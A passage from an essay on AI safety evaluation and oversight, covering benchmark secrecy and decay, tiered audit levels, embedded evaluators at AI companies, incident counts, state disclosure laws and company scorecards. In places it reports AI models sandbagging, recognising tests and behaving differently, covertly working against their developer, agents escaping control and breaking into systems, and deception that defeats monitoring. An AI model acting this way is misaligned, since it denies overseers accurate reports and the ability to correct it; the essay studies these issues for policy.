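Keeping a test secret also hides its mistakes, because outsiders can't check it for wrong answers, lenient grading or poor coverage. R-Judge's records and scoring method were public, so researchers could show that labelling every record unsafe beats five real models on it. If both had been secret, users would have had to trust the official ranking. Developers also have no good way to challenge a bad result on a hidden test, and can't prove that they deserved a good one.

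*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) proposes publishing the procedures but not the questions in current use, as a compromise. An evaluator could explain how it writes and selects questions, what instructions its graders follow and how often they agree. It could also publish old questions when it replaces them, so that outsiders can judge the quality of past tests. This seems clearly better than complete secrecy, but it relies on the current questions resembling the old ones and on the evaluator having a steady supply of replacements.

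Maintaining a supply of new test prompts may be the hardest part of this comparison. For *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five developers of AI safety benchmarks between November 2025 and January 2026. Only one updated his benchmark regularly. He believed AI models would absorb any published prompt almost immediately, so he estimated an expiry date for each dataset. The other four hadn't updated theirs since publication and had no plans to.

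The benchmark developers knew about the problem. The interviewers had tried to limit the discussion to changes in what counts as harmful, but the developers kept raising leaked questions, Goodhart's law and tests on which every model now scores well. They explained that updates take a lot of time and money and bring little reward. One had meant to maintain his benchmark but lost the incentive because he never learned whether anyone was using it. Another needed new data that was hard to get.

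Five people, recruited mainly through professional contacts and social media, are not enough to establish how common this is. But Truong and colleagues mention a similar constraint at HELM, which added only about 20 benchmarks in five years while researchers produced hundreds annually. If most public safety tests are like those of the four developers, they are fully published and not updated, which is the worst case in the MMLU-Pro simulation.

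The interviewees who worked in industry said that safety teams inside companies work very differently, relying on user logs, complaints and attempts to break the model, and constantly adapting their tests. Li and colleagues point out that companies rarely share these tests or let outsiders examine them.

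## Audits, incident records and disclosure rules

Companies already hold most of the information that would show whether a better score means less risk. To see risk shift from one place to another, an outsider needs four things from them:

- access to the model, including versions that only staff or particular customers use
- a list of every test the company ran, including results it didn't publish
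- figures on how much people use each version in each setting
- records of what went wrong

The list of tests would show whether a company had published only the best of several results. The usage figures would show whether its tests covered a shrinking share of use, as in the example of the chat model that people increasingly used as an agent. Irwin's advice that governments publish fuller accounts applies here too, but AI companies have a better reason than finance ministries not to follow it, because some of the information would help attackers.

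### Four levels of audit

An auditor can avoid this problem by examining confidential information and publishing only the conclusions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts do this for frontier developers. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far readers can rely on an audit.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor can still miss |
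|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks, with several versions of one system and the option to turn its filters off | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, glaring gaps in documents | Differences between documents and practice, undisclosed systems |
| AAL-2 | Months, with partial access to models' internals, samples of test logs, and staff interviews | Sloppy practice, cherry-picked results | Problems in anything outside the sample, sophisticated fraud |
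| AAL-3 | Years, with full access to all models and relevant decisions | Most concealment, undisclosed large training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | Continuous, with surprise inspections and checks on the hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

An auditor at AAL-1 takes the company's statements largely on trust, so they would miss much of the gaming described in earlier sections. Auditors can first detect cherry-picking at AAL-2, but they see only samples of the logs. Suppose a developer runs a test five times and publishes the best result. If the auditor has a 20% chance of seeing each log, the chance of seeing at least one of the four unpublished runs is $1 - 0.8^4$, or 59%. A complete list of runs would be better, and test software could produce one automatically.

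Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They very roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000–600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and higher levels several million a year. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible.

The levels describe what auditors should be able to find, but they may find less in practice. In the sandbagging contest, a skilled team with access to the models' internals classified only one of five models correctly at its first attempt. Some of the proposal's contributors work for organisations that would carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo Research. Their arguments may still be right, but this is a reason to run trials in which someone plants problems and counts how many the auditors catch.

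### Why the audit covers the whole company

An auditor can assess one system correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen.

In portfolio blindness, the auditor examines the best-known product and misses a riskier version elsewhere. OpenAI never meant to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so an auditor who looked only at its products could have approved them all and missed the danger. Configuration drift occurs when a company changes a filter or adds a tool after the audit, so the conclusions no longer describe the system in use. Parts that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. For example, a model might refuse a harmful request but answer it when an attacker splits it between two chats. A company may also protect its public service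 well but its model files badly, and a thief who copies the files can run the model without the safeguards.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every place where staff run it. Evaluators cannot check that coverage by testing the finished model.

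Because systems change, Brundage and colleagues want every audit to list its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. This would make it harder to present an old audit as evidence about a new product. The company would have to tell the auditor about changes, or the auditor would have to monitor for them directly. Such monitoring begins only at AAL-2, and in a limited form.

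### What outside testers could do in 2026

Most outside testers had much less to work with. Axios reports that cost was becoming a serious obstacle, in addition to short testing periods and usage caps. The testing company EquiStamp was asked for a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, in which models would have to exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive said that information about a single flaw can cost $50,000–100,000, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, the flaws for a 20-flaw benchmark would cost $1–2 million, not counting the cost of running models on it.

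Testers also depended on the companies' goodwill. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". He attributes short testing periods and limited access to this dependence.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised evaluators "employee-like access" there too. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, although Anthropic became more flexible as the talks went on.

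Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI, based on NDTV, Mowshowitz, Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* and Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

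| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone not on an approved list |
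| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material and, usually, model architecture | Internal Slack messages, according to a critic |
| Publication | No veto; METR can publicly dispute redactions | OpenAI can ask to redact confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

METR's access looks like AAL-2 on Brundage and colleagues' scale, and in some respects goes further. Apollo has the narrower task of checking four claims about whether OpenAI's models might covertly work against the company. Checking specific claims has the advantage that an outsider can show one to be false. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends this design, but warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if the findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

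The most significant restriction on Apollo is that it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that managers had dropped a test to avoid a delay, there might be no written record of it. If OpenAI also declined to confirm it, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited Apollo's conclusions.

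OpenAI told the American broadcaster NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Employees may still be reluctant to talk to assessors. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and that two of them believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this.

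The other agreements vary in how independent they are. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training, so its work is closer to consultancy. At Anthropic, SecureBio needs approval to publish its review of the company's biological and chemical risk assessment. Anthropic pays Accenture, another of its evaluators, and the two companies run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators had argued against such commercial ties in an open letter.

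Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners. METR's freedom to publish improves on ordinary testing, but Anthropic granted it voluntarily and could presumably decline to renew it.

### When incidents contradict a score

Incident records come from actual use, so they can show that a safety score does not hold outside the test. But under-reporting and missing usage figures limit what outsiders can conclude from them.

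Suppose a company's tests imply one destructive error per 100,000 agent tasks, and journalists have confirmed 12 such errors. If the model has done at most 500,000 tasks, the expected number of errors at the tested rate is no more than five, and the chance of 12 or more is at most about 0.5%. The tests therefore very probably understated the error rate in real use, and any unreported errors would strengthen this conclusion. But if the model may have done two million tasks, the expected number is 20, so the 12 confirmed errors don't show that the tests understated the rate.

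A low count is much weaker evidence. If the tests predicted five errors and journalists found two, the model may be safer than its score suggests, or most of the errors may have gone unreported. Under-reporting is probably severe, since companies had reported hardly any of the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues examined.

Officials can struggle to get the records too. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI under the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give detailed information about every incident it knew of. No court has yet tested these claims. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After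 the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem, including by publishing technical and independent reports. It also said that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge.

Even if the figure of 80 is right, readers can't calculate the rate without knowing the number of test runs. Eighty losses of control would be a rate of 0.8% in 10,000 runs, but 0.0008% in ten million. The figure also depends on how hard OpenAI looked and what it counted as a loss of control.

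*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, by Gasser and co-authors in Issues in Science and Technology, cites a March 2026 NIST report, which found that testing before release had become increasingly sophisticated, while monitoring after release still lacked validated methods and even common terms. Without common terms, one company may report as an "incident" what another calls "unexpected behaviour", so nobody can add up their reports.

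### What the laws make visible

Three US states have passed laws requiring developers to disclose some of this information. Most of the deadlines and start dates below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Deadline for reporting a critical incident | Other disclosures and checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days | Published safety frameworks, protection for whistleblowers |
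| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Published frameworks and test results, summaries of risks from internal use |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar duty to report | Independent audits of compliance, due from 2028 |

The RAISE Act covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Before releasing a new or substantially changed model, these developers must publish its intended uses, its restrictions and the results of their risk assessments. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that they must also send the state a summary every three months of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. These summaries give officials some information about internal use, which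 published scores don't cover. Members of the public can also report suspected incidents to the state, which provides a small check on what companies report.

The 72 hours start when a company determines that an incident has happened, or learns facts that make it reasonable to believe so. A company that monitors its agents poorly will therefore have fewer deadlines to meet. In the Hugging Face case, the 72 hours would probably have started for OpenAI only on 19 July, at least eight days after its agents broke in. A regulator could reduce the advantage of poor monitoring by also asking how each company searches for incidents and how many planted failures it catches.

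Reports to the state also may not reach the public. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) treats the reports to New York as confidential and proposes that states exchange them through a platform financial regulators already use. That would help officials compare companies, but outside researchers would still have to rely on the officials.

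New York has started to build the capacity to review what developers submit. Its attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit in November, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, and a new research centre at Binghamton University will test advanced systems and help review companies' frameworks. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, so embarrassment may deter a large developer more than the fine.

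Illinois adds an outside compliance audit, but this mainly checks whether a company kept its promises, so a company with a vague framework could pass every year. None of the three laws appears to require a developer to disclose every test it ran or how much people use its models in each setting. An outsider could therefore learn of an incident but still be unable to calculate a failure rate.

European rules cover more kinds of risk than the California and New York laws. In Brundage and colleagues' comparison, the code of practice under the EU's AI Act fully covers misuse, unintended behaviour and information security, and partly covers social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. The two state laws fully cover only information security and leave out social harms. The AI Act also requires companies to report serious incidents involving either general-purpose models with "systemic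 risk", a category meant for the most capable models, or "high-risk" systems, a category that depends largely on what a system is for, such as screening job applicants. It adds surveillance of high-risk systems once they are on the market.

In the United States, Congress could still override the state laws. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported that there was no comprehensive federal law as of 2 December. The leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it to override only weaker state laws, expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build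 their successors, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The two versions would have nearly opposite effects on what outsiders can see.

### Scorecards for companies

Few people have time to read twelve safety frameworks, so outside groups grade them. As with other scores, companies can improve these grades without reducing exposure to risk.

The Future of Life Institute's index relies on expert judgement, and its best grade for a safety framework was Anthropic's B-. Stelling and colleagues used a more detailed method, with 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover identifying, analysing and treating risks, and governing the process. The twelve companies scored between 8% and 35%.

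Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 52% if it adopted every good practice already in some company's framework. They meant this as encouragement, but because they graded written frameworks, a company could game the score by copying the best passages from its rivals. It could then outscore all of them without changing its models or tests. Expert reviewers might notice that the company's practices didn't match its framework, but their judgements are harder to reproduce, and a new panel could grade the same company differently.

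Grades can also discourage honesty, as a register of gaps can. If reviewers mark a company down for each incident it discloses, they favour its more secretive competitors. If they reward companies just for disclosing, they may get vague statements like those in UK annual reports.

None of this proves that companies have gamed either scorecard, and the low results suggest that few have tried very hard. The incentive to game them is still weak because a poor grade doesn't stop a release. If insurers or government buyers started to require a minimum grade, we would expect the frameworks to improve faster than the practices they describe. Graders could prepare for this by checking a sample of each company's promises against what it did, although they would need the kind of access an auditor has.

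### Do evaluation regimes give false assurance?

A flawed test can be worse than none if people trust the result. A hospital that would otherwise have been more careful might give an agent access to patient records because it passed a safety evaluation. Gasser and co-authors argue that the problem affects the whole system of testing, not just particular tests. Evaluators and developers work under the same competitive pressures, and developers learn what evaluators look for. Replacing each gamed benchmark with a harder one helps only until developers adapt.

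An AI model can recognise a test and change its behaviour, but an ordinary test doesn't retrain it. The claim in *Issues in Science and Technology* that models absorb the lessons of an evaluation while it is still going on, with no human involved, is therefore partly overstated. Lasting adaptation comes later, when a developer trains a model on similar tasks or picks the version with the best score. An auditor with access to the training data and the list of tests could look for both practices.

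Defenders of evaluation seem right that models should be tested, because otherwise people would have only the companies' word that the models are safe. Tests have also led to stronger safeguards for Astra and the shelving of its successor, and English ambulance services got faster under a target that some of them gamed. But evaluators can still repeat the hospital's mistake of treating a narrow result as a general one, so much depends on how they word their conclusions. A weak test can support the claim "We found no evidence in three weeks that the model can reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack", but not the claim "The model is safe".

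Gasser and co-authors propose to keep measuring, but to have regulators and evaluators check regularly whether each measure still tracks what it was meant to track. Warning signs would include a sudden rise to near-perfect scores, leading models that become hard to tell apart, leaked questions, and better scores without better results in real use. Evaluators would report several measures separately, so that an improvement in one couldn't hide a decline in another. Every major evaluation framework would also have a sunset clause, so that it would expire unless someone showed that it still worked.

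One proposal is that when a measure fails, the institution should ask why it trusted that measure, as well as find a new one. For example, if every model suddenly passes a jailbreak test, a regulator could write harder jailbreaks. It could also ask whether fixed prompts are a sensible way to predict what a persistent attacker will do, and why nobody compared the test with real attacks.

Gasser and co-authors' preference for procedures over fixed targets is riskier. They would rather specify who takes part in a decision and what counts as evidence of harm than set a number in advance. This allows for surprises, but it also lets a developer reinterpret an inconvenient result. xAI's 50% limit on dishonesty was crude, but outsiders could at least check it. Gasser and co-authors' example from medicine suggests a better compromise. American guidance on AI medical devices has companies set out in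 advance how they will modify a device and check each modification. An AI developer could similarly publish a limit together with the date and conditions for reviewing it.

Sunset clauses also require someone to fund replacement benchmarks. Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five benchmark developers, four of whom had never updated their benchmarks. If those benchmarks expired, a regulator might have nothing to replace them with, and companies would face fewer tests. A regulator could avoid this by funding the next version before the old one expires. Running both versions on the same models for a while would also show how far the old scores had drifted.
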